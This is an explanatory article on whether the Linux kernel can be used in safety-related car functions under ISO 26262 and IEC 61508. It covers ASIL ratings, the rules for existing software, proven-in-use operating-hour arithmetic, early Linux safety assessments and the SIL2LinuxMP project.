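# Linux in safety-related automotive systems and the ELISA project

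## What ISO 26262 expects of software and how Linux is developed

Linux is an operating system kernel, the program that shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs. Linus Torvalds released it in 1991, and several thousand people, many of them at technology companies, now develop it in public. Many cars already use it for navigation and entertainment. Carmakers would also like to use it for functions whose failure could injure someone, such as warning displays and driver assistance. Those functions fall under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. The Linux developers have never followed this standard. Since 2002, before the standard existed, engineers have tried in several ways to show that Linux can be safe for such functions anyway. They began with studies and industry projects, continued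 from 2019 in the Linux Foundation's ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), and have recently worked on commercial products.

ISO 26262 is the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Following ISO 26262, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. This definition allows some risk to remain and covers only malfunctions. A camera that works as designed but cannot see through fog falls under a different standard.

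### From a dark warning lamp to an ASIL

In a recent car, the red brake warning lamp is a picture on a screen, the digital instrument cluster. A computer draws it when the brake controller reports a fault such as lost brake fluid. Engineers call such lamps telltales.

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A team lists the ways the function can go wrong: the lamp stays dark when it should light, lights without cause or lights too late. It then rates each malfunction in a given driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. How Tech's *Developing Dependable Linux Systems* (2026) also gives these three factors as the basis of the levels. Severity goes up to S3 (fatal injuries are likely), exposure up to E4 (the situation is an everyday one) and controllability up to C3 (the driver can hardly avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the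 ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously the team must work. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding them: S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A lower sum gives QM, for quality management, which requires only ordinary good practice.

A team might rate the severity of the unlit warning lamp S3, because a driver who doesn't know that the brakes are failing may hit another car at speed. It might rate exposure E4, because driving at speed is an everyday situation, and controllability C1, because most drivers will feel a soft pedal and slow down in time. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. Another team could rate controllability C2 and arrive at ASIL C, or could count only the rare trips on which the brakes are already faulty and arrive at QM. The ratings are judgements, and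 a good deal of expense depends on them.

The resulting safety goal, or top-level safety requirement, is that the cluster must warn the driver while the brake controller reports a fault. This goal is rated ASIL B. It also includes a time limit and a safe state, such as a visibly blank screen, so that the driver at least knows something is wrong.

Most of the cluster has no such goal. *Achieving full ASIL-B level functional safety (FuSa) for Automotive Clusters* (2026) describes most cluster components as QM developments and argues for bringing certain ones up to ASIL B. Albertella's *Telltale Safety Analysis* (2023), a working page of the ELISA project, likewise distinguishes the general dashboard display, which is not safety-related, from the telltales within it. Safety-related and other software then run on one computer, which engineers call mixed criticality.

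IEC 61508 uses a different scale, the Safety Integrity Level, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). The early work on Linux aimed at SILs. The two scales have no exact conversion.

### Why the standard looks at how people wrote the software

Hardware wears out, and a manufacturer can measure how often a type of chip fails. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for such random failures. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

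Software does not wear out. With the same inputs and the same internal state it does the same thing every time, so every failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. Such a mistake is called a systematic fault, and every copy of the program contains it from the day of release. Its failures can look random because the combination of inputs and timing that triggers them may be rare, but there is no physical process from which to calculate a failure rate. Measuring a rate is also hard, since one computer would take about 11,000 years to run for a hundred million hours. A fleet of a million cars could collect those hours within a year, but only after the cars were on the road, and after every software update it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

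So for software the standard instead regulates how people write requirements, design, code and test, and how they connect these steps. Process-based assurance means inferring from a disciplined process that the software is fit for use. This inference is indirect, because a team can follow every clause and still ship a deadly bug. Excellent code can also come from people who have never read the standard. Much of the argument about Linux comes from this gap between following the process and producing good software.

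The steps form a V. On the left side, the team works from the general to the specific. It first derives a functional safety requirement from the safety goal for the lamp. If the screen does not show the lamp when the brake controller calls for it, the cluster must detect this and alert the driver some other way. The team then writes technical safety requirements, which assign tasks to particular hardware and software and set deadlines in milliseconds. Part 6 of ISO 26262 governs the software steps that follow. Clause 6 covers software safety requirements, clause 7 the software architecture, and clause 8 the design and coding of units, the smallest pieces that can be tested alone. One unit might compute a checksum over the pixels where the lamp should be and compare it with a stored value.

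The team then works up the right side of the V, where each test corresponds to the step at the same height on the left. The team checks the software units against their design (clause 9), the assembled software against the architecture (clause 10), and the finished software, in an environment like the real one, against the software safety requirements (clause 11). It then tests the whole system and finally validates the safety goal in a vehicle.

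The ASIL determines which methods the team should use at each step. Tables in the standard mark a method as recommended or highly recommended for each level. NVIDIA's public process documents shorten these ratings to strings such as abCD, where a lower-case letter means the method is recommended at that ASIL and a capital means it is highly recommended. Branch coverage, which measures whether tests have taken each decision in the code both ways, would be aBCD in that notation. The standard grades its coding rules the same way. They discourage recursion, unconditional jumps and requesting memory while the program runs, because these make behaviour harder to predict.

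Traceability links the stages of the V. Shape of Code's *A safety critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) describes the traditional approach, which it calls idealised, as checking that every requirement is documented and can be traced to design, source code, tests and test results. A reviewer should be able to start from the requirement about the dark lamp and find the function that implements it, the tests that check it and their results. Code that can't be traced back to a requirement is suspect, because nobody has said what it should do.

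### Components without a car

Development under the V-model starts from a known vehicle. Suppliers of chips and operating systems don't know the vehicle in advance, so ISO 26262 has a few concepts for developing products without that knowledge.

A *Safety Element out of Context* (SEooC) is a component that a supplier develops for assumed safety requirements, before knowing which vehicle system will use it. In its *Approach for Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux*, NVIDIA treats Linux as an SEooC. It assumes an architecture and a set of safety uses, derives technical safety requirements from these, and qualifies the kernel, libraries and start-up programs against those requirements.

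An *assumption of use* is a condition that a component's supplier relies on and that the integrator (the company that builds the component into a product) must fulfil. For example, an operating system supplier might assume that a separate watchdog circuit restarts the computer when the kernel hangs. If the carmaker leaves out the watchdog, the supplier's safety argument does not hold for that car.

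*Freedom from interference* is the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and break a safety requirement. For example, the navigation program must not overwrite the memory of the program that checks the brake lamp, or take so much processor time that the check runs too late. An operating system has to prevent both, but failures can also spread through the operating system itself.

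A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For an operating system, it might include the claim that memory protection protects the lamp checker from corruption, with the requirement, the design analysis and the test results as evidence. An assessor examines whether the evidence supports the claim.

### The kernel

Processors that run Linux have a user mode and a kernel mode. A program in user mode can access only the memory assigned to it, and it must make a system call, a controlled entry into the kernel, to read a file or draw on the screen. Code in kernel mode can access all memory and devices.

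Linux runs its scheduler, memory management, file systems, network code and device drivers in kernel mode, in one address space. Memory protection separates user programs from one another and from the kernel, but it does little to protect one part of the kernel from another. A wrong pointer in a sound driver can overwrite the scheduler's list of tasks, causing the program that checks the brake lamp to stop or run late. Some operating systems sold for safety uses, such as QNX, run most drivers in user mode to contain such faults.

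Under ISO 26262, when elements with different ASILs share a computer, the developer must either show freedom from interference between them or develop all of them to the highest ASIL present. Read literally, this rule makes the sound driver in the cluster ASIL B software, along with everything else in that kernel.

Configuration reduces the problem somewhat. Before building a kernel, an engineer chooses from well over ten thousand options, and the build leaves out the code for those not selected. An instrument cluster computer needs drivers for its own few chips and perhaps one file system, so its kernel contains a small part of the published source. But two carmakers using the same version of Linux may then run quite different kernels, and test results from one only partly apply to the other.

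The news site Phoronix counted 41,605,120 lines in the full Linux kernel source on 1 November 2026, a figure repeated in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026). About 31.4 million of these are code and the rest are comments and blank lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

### How a change gets into Linux

A developer who wants to change the kernel sends a patch, a text file that lists the altered lines, to a public mailing list and revises it after other developers comment. According to *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, each subsystem, such as networking or memory management, usually has a maintainer, who decides whether to take the patch into a separate copy of the source. Maintainers pass collections of patches upward, and only Torvalds can merge them into the mainline, the official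 version. Torvalds cannot read every patch. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, from 2011, he picked 112 directly and mostly relied on the maintainers for the rest. Those maintainers rely in turn on the maintainers below them, and the documentation calls this a chain of trust.

Linux kernel releases follow a regular cycle, which opens with a merge window of about two weeks when nearly all new features go in. Torvalds closes the window with a first release candidate and publishes another roughly every week, while developers submit only fixes. There are normally between six and nine candidates in all. The main measure of readiness is the list of regressions, things that worked in an earlier version and no longer do. Developers try to fix all the known ones, but most versions are released with a handful left, because waiting longer would pile up changes for the next cycle. A stable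 team then issues updates for a little over one cycle, accepting only patches that fix a significant bug and are already in the mainline. Some versions get long-term support, which depends on a maintainer with the need and the time to provide it.

Carter and Hermansen (2026), in *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux*, report a release every eight to nine weeks and nearly ten changes an hour. The pace has since increased. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, reports that version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, had 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. Over nine weeks, that is about twelve changes an hour. The merge window for 7.4 alone brought in 19,671 commits, against 12,468 for version 7.0 earlier in the year.

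Torvalds attributes most of the surge to AI tools that find bugs and suggest patches. An assessor might welcome the fixes but worry about the load on reviewers, since human review is Linux's main quality control. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the patches for one development stream looked like low-priority AI-driven work, and described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". The maintainers now also use AI models to help with review.

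Outsiders can see only part of the review a patch gets. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) found that 54 percent of the changes in that version had a tag naming a reviewer and 9.4 percent had a tag naming a tester. The shares actually reviewed and tested are probably higher, because maintainers often read patches without adding a tag and companies run automated tests on the collected source. But someone who needs evidence that a particular change was reviewed or tested may find no record of it.

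### Why carmakers want it anyway

One reason for carmakers to use Linux is cost, since it has no licence fee and does not make them depend on the one company that owns a proprietary system. In *Linux in Safety Critical Systems*, a talk from before ELISA began, Stewart (2018) described the choice as one between giving profits to software vendors and investing in alternatives. Stewart's list of Linux's attractions included security, support for multicore processors, experts at every level of skill, and hardware support that no other system matched.

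Chip makers write much of Linux's hardware support themselves. By Corbet's count, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Renesas and NXP, which all sell chips for cars, together supplied about 11 percent of the changes in version 7.0. A carmaker who picks one of their processors will often find that Linux already runs on it. Carmakers can also hire engineers who know Linux, because it is widely used in phones, servers and the cloud.

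A richer operating system also allows richer functions. Trefz (2026), a product manager at the automotive software company Elektrobit, points out that clusters have typically used a small real-time operating system to check the telltales after something else has drawn them. According to Trefz, that system is so limited that telltales on wide modern screens do little more than the lamps of nearly a century ago. Trefz proposes that Linux render the telltales safely itself. Elektrobit sells Linux to carmakers, so this is also a sales argument, but the limitation is real.

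A car with a network connection needs security fixes quickly, and the Linux stable team supplies them. Version 5.2 received 21 updates during its three months of support in 2019. In a safety-related product, each update would change software that had already been assessed. The supplier would then have to work out what the change affects and repeat part of the verification, but delaying the update would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed.

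Stewart listed two gaps. The first was hard real-time behaviour, a guaranteed response within a deadline. That gap has narrowed since 2024, when kernel developers merged the last main parts of the long-running real-time patches into the mainline. The second was a development process that demonstrably complies with a safety standard.

### What an assessor would not find

*Safe Systems by OSS* (Ahmann, 2025) reduces what safety standards require of the development process to structured requirements, tests that trace back to them, documents kept consistent with the code, and maintenance over decades. The Linux project lacks the following work products that the V-model calls for.

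1. **An agreement with the supplier.** ISO 26262 calls for a development interface agreement, in which customer and supplier divide the safety work between them. Nobody can sign one for the kernel community. MacGregor, in *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project*, develops a proposal by Lukas Bulwahn for a "Pseudo-DIA" that would describe the relationship without a signature. Ahmann and Albertella (2025), in *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux*, add that a customer has less influence on maintainers than on an ordinary supplier, can hardly direct or train the developers, and cannot hold a community liable, although a company that sells a Linux product may be.
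2. **Software safety requirements.** As Codethink's *New approach to safety* puts it, the Linux process does not include formal documentation of requirements, architecture and design; ELISA members have started to write some for parts of the kernel.
3. **An architectural design, with a safety analysis of it.** Plenty of technical description exists, in the kernel's own documentation and in mailing list archives. None of it is a complete, maintained model in which an analyst can ask how a failure in one part would reach another. MacGregor, in *Architecture of the Linux Operating System*, has to begin with the question of how finely to divide the kernel at all.
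4. **Unit designs and code that follow safety coding rules.** Linux has a coding style, and maintainers enforce it, but its aims are readability and ease of maintenance. Kernel functions routinely request memory while they run and jump to a shared exit point when an error occurs, two habits that the tables in ISO 26262 discourage.
5. **Unit tests with a coverage target.** The source tree contains many tests, and companies run far more of their own. A maintainer can accept a patch that comes with none, and no project-wide rule says how much of the code the tests must exercise.
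6. **Tests against requirements on the target hardware.** Without written requirements such tests have nothing to check against. The carmaker would have to run them in any case, since the Linux developers have never seen the cluster computer.
7. **Traceability.** Git, the version control system that Torvalds wrote for the kernel, records who changed each line, when, and usually why. That history is better than many commercial suppliers can offer. It connects code to people and reasons, though, where the standard wants code connected to requirements and tests.
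8. **A safety manual.** An SEooC comes with its assumptions of use in writing. The kernel has no such list, so an integrator who wants to rely on memory protection or the scheduler must work out the conditions alone.

A company that tried to write all of this afterwards for its own configuration would be documenting millions of lines of code that other people wrote and that change every few weeks. The people who first assessed Linux therefore turned to the separate rules that safety standards have for existing software.

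## The first assessments of Linux and the rules for existing software, 2002 to 2011

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, commissioned the first of these assessments with the Ministry of Defence and the civil aviation regulator. Engineers were starting to build safety systems on general-purpose products such as Linux and Windows, and the agencies wanted a practical way to judge them. *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems* (Pierce, 2002), published as HSE Research Report 011, examined version 2.4 of the kernel as supplied in an ordinary Linux distribution. For this scoping study, Pierce, an engineer at the consultancy CSE International, searched the literature, read samples of the code, measured its complexity with a tool and drew on colleagues' experience.

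### Pierce's criteria and evidence

A program can check the answer it gets from a mathematical library and reject a bad one, but it can't protect itself from the operating system that runs its checks. Pierce therefore set three criteria. Designers must know the operating system's behaviour precisely enough that no mistaken belief about it causes a hazard (C1). That behaviour must suit the application (C2). The features the application uses must fail rarely enough for the application's integrity level (C3).

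On C1, Pierce found manual pages, textbooks and POSIX, a standard for the system calls of Unix-like systems, but no single document that covered functions, timing, capacity, overload and behaviour after a failure. The manual pages described each call separately, although an operating system's response to a call depends heavily on earlier calls. Pierce wanted someone to write a single specification, as precise as practicable, and test Linux against it.

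On C2, Linux separated the memory of different programs reasonably well, except that a program with administrator rights could write anywhere in memory through a special file. It was weaker at separating programs in time. The scheduler gave every program some processor time but did not guarantee when. The timer on a PC ticked only every 10 milliseconds, and a faulty device could swamp the kernel with interrupts. The kernel usually stopped for good after an internal error, so a system that had to recover quickly needed a watchdog. Pierce ruled out Linux for hard deadlines of a few milliseconds but saw no obstacle to using it for air traffic displays and railway control rooms, which can wait half a second or so. None of Pierce's candidate applications was an embedded computer like a car's instrument cluster, though a warning lamp can usually tolerate a similar delay.

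Pierce proposed a hazard analysis for a particular application, based on earlier work at the University of York on aircraft software. The York researchers had analysed the failure of each system call separately and learned little about the whole system. Pierce's framework therefore starts from six functions that a safety application needs, such as secure and timely data flow or controlled access to the processor. Twelve services, including scheduling and partitioning, support these functions, and the system calls deliver the services. The analyst applies five guidewords to each function: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

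Pierce worked through an omission in the data flow, where a program's data never arrives. The sender could have crashed, never started, or never been run by the scheduler. The analyst turns each possible cause into a requirement and assigns someone to meet it. Linux 2.4 had no independent watchdog for application programs, so the system's designers might add a hardware card that checks whether signals arrive in the right order and at the right intervals. A railway signalling system with a commercial operating system already used such a card. Pierce judged Linux weak in two areas the framework covers, timely data flow and monitoring of the system's own health.

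For C3, Pierce considered field experience, tests and analysis of the code. Estimates of the number of Linux users went as high as 18 million, but hardly anyone had recorded failures. A volunteer registry of 125,000 computers showed an average running time of 35 days, but this was weak evidence about reliability because the registry did not record why machines stopped. Pierce's own firm had experienced more than 30,000 hours between failures, possibly close to 50,000. The Linux Test Project had about 550 tests, but none could be traced to a specification, and nobody knew how much of the code they exercised. The code samples were tidy and mostly simple in structure but did not follow the usual rules for safety-related C.

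Pierce concluded that Linux would be broadly acceptable for SIL 1 and SIL 2, given suitable hardware and an analysis of what its failures could do in the application. SIL 3 certification might be feasible after about six to eight person-years of work to write the specification, build tests from it, measure their coverage and inspect the suspicious code. That estimate covered one fixed kernel on one ordinary type of PC. Pierce thought SIL 4 unlikely, because such applications tend to have hard deadlines and nobody could reasonably produce the evidence required.

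The step from this evidence to SIL 2 is the weakest part of the study. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, two or three times what Pierce's firm had seen. The only figure in the SIL 2 range came from a reliability model by the consultancy Adelard. In that model, a fault that often causes failures has probably been found already, and one that almost never does adds little to the failure rate. In the worst case, between these extremes, each remaining fault adds at most 1/(eT) to the failure rate, where T is the total operating time so far and e is about 2.718. Pierce assumed 100 faults and 20,000 computers in use for a year. If those computers ran continuously, T is 1.75 × 10⁸ hours and the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. But Pierce had rounded the number of faults up from about 60 published fixes, and the bound depends on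 users noticing failures and developers removing their causes.

Pierce also used "a SIL 2 operating system" in an unusual sense, to mean one with adequate evidence that its failure rate is low enough to support SIL 2 functions. This approach came from British air traffic rules, which require evidence about the product. IEC 61508 also has requirements for how the software was developed, and a low failure rate does not show that the developers met them.

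Mc Guire (2007) replied in *Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context* that most of the criticisms were well founded but applied to the older 2.4 kernel. Mc Guire was safety coordinator of OSADL, an industry association for open-source software in automation. By 2007 the 2.6 series had version control in Git, a defined release cycle, better real-time behaviour and roughly 3,000 tests in the Linux Test Project. It still had no single specification. Mc Guire thought this was tolerable if applications used only the calls in the POSIX standard, for which test suites existed.

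Mc Guire also argued that the kernel's size was less of a problem than it seemed. The kernel source then had 2.4 million lines, but Mc Guire estimated that a build for a PC processor used about 175,000. Mc Guire called this "quite close" to the 30,000-line commercial kernel in a worked example in IEC 61508, though it is nearly six times as large. The estimate also excludes all device drivers, and a real product would need some.

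Mc Guire was stricter than Pierce about field experience and held that operating hours alone would not support even SIL 1. In Mc Guire's view, years of uninterrupted running on the old 2.0 and 2.2 kernels were no evidence for version 2.6.22. One of the alternatives Mc Guire listed was to document how the community develops the kernel and argue that the quality is at least comparable to what the standard's process would produce.

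### The routes for existing software in IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, made clearer provision for such arguments. Codethink points out that the software part of the standard assumes a team writing software for a defined purpose, whereas open-source developers publish theirs for anyone to use in any way, with no warranty. The 2010 edition offers three routes for existing software, which Stewart (2025) quotes in *Zephyr*. Each also requires a safety manual.

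**Route 1S, compliant development,** is for software whose developers followed IEC 61508 in the first place. This excludes Linux.

**Route 2S, proven in use,** relies on operating records. The 2010 text was defective because it sent the reader to a clause in the part of the standard on complete systems, which excludes software. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) supplied the missing conditions and limited the route to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The user must document all the combinations of input data, execution sequences and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that they occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency. Nobody could list every combination of inputs and timings for a kernel that serves dozens of programs at once. The processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour must also be identical. According to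 a note, hidden internal states can still make the software behave differently. An operating system has many such states. When someone asked on a mailing list whether Linux could ever be certified, Ladkin (2018), in *Critical systems Linux*, pointed to the 2016 document.

**Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development,** is for software that people developed in some other way. It has nine conditions:

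1. Safety requirements as precise as those for new software at the same level.
2. Evidence that the desired safety properties have been considered.
3. A design description precise enough to show that the software meets its requirements.
4. Evidence that covers the integration with the hardware.
5. Systematic verification, with documented tests and reviews of all parts of the design and code.
6. Evidence that functions the system does not need cannot stop it from being safe.
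7. Identification of all credible failure mechanisms, with measures against them.
8. A fixed configuration, run-time environment and, where necessary, build system.
9. Use only within the assumptions in the safety manual.

Route 3S lets a company write the documents years after the code, but it hardly reduces their number. The SIL2LinuxMP project later tried this route for Linux. Stewart describes how Zephyr, a much smaller open-source operating system, has used it. Zephyr's founders had safety in mind from the start, and the project now aims at SIL 3. It first brought the code of a long-term support version into line with safety coding rules. Repeating that work for each release proved impractical, so the project moved it into the main line of development, which required the maintainers' agreement. By December 2025 Zephyr had formal approval of its concept, but it still had to complete the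 requirements, the safety analysis and the test coverage. The Linux kernel is far larger, and a company that used this route for it would also have to either repeat the work for each release or persuade the maintainers.

A supplier may also combine routes. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, gives the example of using Route 2 for an old release with a long record, Route 3 for the changes since then and Route 1 for future development. The last step is the obstacle for Linux, because the kernel developers would have to start following the standard.

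### What ISO 26262 offers instead

ISO 26262 has two clauses for existing software, both in its part 8.

Clause 12 covers how to qualify software components. The team writes down the component's requirements, configuration, interfaces, known errors and behaviour under abnormal conditions. It then tests the component against those requirements, in normal operation and when something fails, and shows that no known error could violate a safety requirement. At ASIL D it must also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The qualification is valid only while the code is unchanged.

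This works well for a checksum library with a dozen functions. For Linux, a team would first have to write the missing requirements and then go through the kernel's long list of known bugs. The first security update would then change the qualified code. ETAS (2026), an automotive software supplier, describes clause 12 as a path for "less complex" automotive applications. The ISO 26262 family had no scheme that took account of the complexity of existing software until ISO/PAS 8926 in 2024.

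Clause 14 covers the proven-in-use argument. The carmaker defines the candidate, which may be a whole system or one element of it. The carmaker also accounts for every change to the candidate and its surroundings, and counts the candidate's hours on the road. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), a guideline to the standard, includes a worked example in which the analysis of changes comes before the target values. An incident counts against the candidate if someone reports it to the manufacturer, the candidate caused it, and it could have violated a safety goal.

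### How many hours without an incident

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains when the failure rate of software can be estimated from its operating record. If the inputs that trigger faults occur rarely, independently and with the same likelihood at all times, the failures follow a Poisson process, the standard model for random events with a constant average rate.

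In a Poisson process with rate r, the probability of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−rt). To claim with a given confidence that the true rate is below r, one needs enough hours that a clean record would be correspondingly unlikely at that rate:

t = −ln(1 − confidence) / r

Clause 14 requires 70 percent confidence and sets a maximum incident rate for each ASIL. The last column of the table assumes a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year.

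| Level | Incident rate below | Hours without an incident | Time for a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 11 days |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 110 days |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3 years |

For the brake warning lamp at ASIL B, the requirement is −ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁸ hours. The million cars drive 4 × 10⁸ hours a year, so they would reach it in about 110 days. A single incident would roughly double the requirement, to 2.4 × 10⁸ hours. The 70 percent confidence level is also lenient, because a candidate whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 30 percent chance of a clean record and would then pass.

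Users of IEC 61508 normally ask for 95 percent confidence, which raises the factor from 1.2 to 3.0, but the target failure rates are less demanding. Schäbe and Braband give 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure as the minimum for SIL 1. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives 30 million hours for SIL 2 because it uses the strict end of the SIL 2 failure-rate band; the lenient end would require 3 million.

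A large carmaker could collect any of these totals, and Linux as a whole has run for far longer. The main difficulty is that the hours must come from the same software doing the same job, with someone recording the failures.

### Why the hours do not carry over to Linux

Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component must usually be treated as a different one after a bug fix, so the count starts again. Version 5.2 had 21 updates in three months, and at that pace the count would restart about every four days. In four days the million cars drive 4.4 million hours. A clean record over that period supports only a rate below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would not be enough even for ASIL A. A carmaker could freeze one version for 110 days, but known security holes would then stay open for that long.

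The 61508 Association lets a supplier pool the operating hours from an unbroken series of releases, provided there is a quantitative justification. Even if most fixes change only a few lines, that justification is hard to produce for a kernel whose parts have so little protection from one another.

Linux's operating hours are also split across different configurations and processors. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a proven-in-use argument usually requires a completely identical software binary and processor chip. Under that condition, the billions of hours that Linux has run on phones and in data centres do not count towards its use in a car.

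Even unchanged software can fail when it is put to a new use. Schäbe and Braband give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused the navigation computers of Ariane 4 and cut back testing because the software had caused no failure in 116 flights. Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways, and on its first flight, in 1996, a number grew too large for its variable and both the main and backup computers crashed. The use can also change slowly while the machine stays the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast.

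Most of the hours don't test the warning lamp, because it is supposed to stay dark while the brakes work. A cluster that could never light the lamp would show no failures during those hours. If one car in a thousand develops a brake fault each year, the million cars would need the lamp about 300 times in 110 days. Even if it lit every time, the carmaker could claim with 70 percent confidence only that the lamp fails less than once in 250 demands.

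The formula also assumes that the manufacturer hears of every failure. A driver whose cluster goes blank for a second and then recovers will probably not call the dealer. If only one incident in ten reaches the manufacturer, ten times as many operating hours without a reported failure are needed, so ASIL B would take the million cars three years instead of 110 days. The 61508 Association therefore expects suppliers to estimate the true fault rate from the reported one. It also wants auditable records of how many copies are in use, and does not accept block sales of licences that nobody can trace to a running machine. A carmaker can count its own cars, but nobody can count the copies of Linux because anyone may download it and pass it on. Server administrators also often restart a crashed machine without reporting the failure.

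## SIL2LinuxMP and the attempt to show an equivalent process, 2012 to 2018

In 2012 OSADL turned Mc Guire's idea of arguing from the kernel community's own process into an industrial project called SIL2LinuxMP. It held a kick-off meeting in Cologne on 24 July. The next day it met TÜV Rheinland, a company that assesses products against safety standards.

*OSADL SIL2LinuxMP successfully kicked off* (Mc Guire, 2012) described the goal as a certified platform for mobile controllers, robots and injection-moulding machines. The platform was Linux with the real-time patches on an ordinary dual-core board, and TÜV Rheinland was to validate it between late 2012 and mid-2014. Participants would receive a "certification data package" of arguments and evidence to reuse in their own products, but would have to get their applications certified separately.

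OSADL wanted enough companies to sign a letter of intent before it launched the project. Work began only in April 2015, ten months after the end date in the first timetable. Mc Guire's *GNU/Linux for Safety Related Systems* then gave mid-2017 as the new target.

The project covered the boot loader, the kernel, the C library and a root file system with a few utilities. *Collaborate on Linux for Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Bulwahn, 2018) lists BMW Car IT (where Bulwahn worked), the robot maker KUKA and, from 2017, Intel as full members. Eleven companies, including Bosch, Elektrobit and Renesas, joined as reviewing members. Experts from two certification bodies also took part, including Schäbe, whose work on operating hours was discussed in the previous section. The core working team had four people.

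### The argument

OSADL's project page, *SIL2LinuxMP*, rules out two routes for Linux, compliant development and proven in use. The remaining option was route 3S, the assessment of non-compliant development, which OSADL called "compliant non-compliant development". The project planned first to collect arguments that the kernel's development process was equivalent to a compliant one, and to develop methods to cover the gaps. It then planned to apply these arguments and methods to a particular board and kernel, adding tests where the evidence was insufficient.

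Platschek (2017), in *Analyzing the Software Development Life-Cycle using Data-Mining Techniques*, lists the assumptions behind this route. Together with OSADL's description they give roughly this argument:

1. The standard sets objectives for each stage of development, and a team can achieve them by methods other than the prescribed ones.
2. The kernel community has a development process, follows it, and achieves most of the objectives that way.
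3. An assessor can find the objectives it misses, and the project can make up for them with more analysis and tests.
4. Selected parts and properties of Linux are therefore good enough for SIL 2.

The competence objective, for example, can be met by more than one method. IEC 61508 requires people to be competent for their tasks, and a company usually shows this with training records. No one keeps such records for several thousand kernel developers, but Git contains all of their accepted patches, and Platschek wanted to judge competence from that history. The same data might show whether reviewers were independent of authors, and which patches had too little review for their complexity.

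Route 3S only partly supports separating objectives from methods. It does not require a particular development process, but it does require documents that the kernel community does not write, however well it reviews patches. Even if SIL2LinuxMP had perfectly demonstrated an equivalent process, it would still have had to write most of those documents.

Mc Guire argued that the kernel process was rigorous partly because Linux had survived, writing in 2012 that without rigorous processes a project of that size "would have exploded a long time ago". This is a fair argument that the process can handle growth but a poor one for SIL 2, because most users put up with an occasional crash.

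The written rules are better evidence. Before each merge window, an integration tree called linux-next combines the maintainers' patches to expose conflicts. Every maintainer who joins gets the same message, which requires that the patches have been posted publicly, reviewed and "successfully unit tested". According to *Discussion of Statistical Methods for SIL2LinuxMP* (Mc Guire, 2016), even Greg Kroah-Hartman, who runs the stable releases, received it. But the message does not prove that anyone ran the tests. Platschek called it a major challenge to show that Linux development follows its defined process.

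Bulwahn emphasized that the Linux development process had improved over time. Linux had been in continuous development for more than 25 years, and the community fixed problems in its process when they became pressing. Bulwahn therefore ruled out a separate kernel for safety uses. If a company copied the kernel and maintained a private "safety" version, that version would be developed outside the process on which the argument rests.

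### The mapping to ISO 26262

The project aimed at IEC 61508, but carmakers needed a result under ISO 26262. In *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP*, Mc Guire (2014) proposed treating Linux as an ASIL B Safety Element out of Context, with autonomous driving as the use case, and qualifying it under clause 12, which covers existing software components.

| What clause 12 asks for | What the project would offer |
|---|---|
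| A known ASIL | ASIL B |
| Known requirements | A subset of POSIX |
| A specification | POSIX, the Single UNIX Specification and the POSIX profiles for embedded systems |
| Evidence that the component meets it | A POSIX test suite and long-term measurements from OSADL's test farm |
| Qualification from another domain | The result under route 3S of IEC 61508 |

This gave Linux a ready-made specification, but POSIX covers only part of what a safety function needs. In an instrument cluster, the program that checks the brake warning lamp might use a system call to wake every 50 milliseconds. POSIX defines that call but sets no limit on how late the program may wake on a loaded system. The program also needs the graphics driver to check the pixels, and POSIX does not cover graphics drivers. The last row is a further problem because the ASIL B claim relied on a SIL 2 result that did not exist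 yet.

Mc Guire concluded that Linux at ASIL B was "doable" and added that "we do not see it as high-risk at this point".

### Counting faults in the patch history

IEC 61508 combines testing with analysis. In *Kernel DLC Metrics, Statistic Analysis and Bug-Patterns*, Mc Guire considered traditional testing relatively ineffective for a system as complex as Linux and wanted the argument to rely mainly on analysis. The team hoped to use the patch history to estimate how many faults remained in a given kernel.

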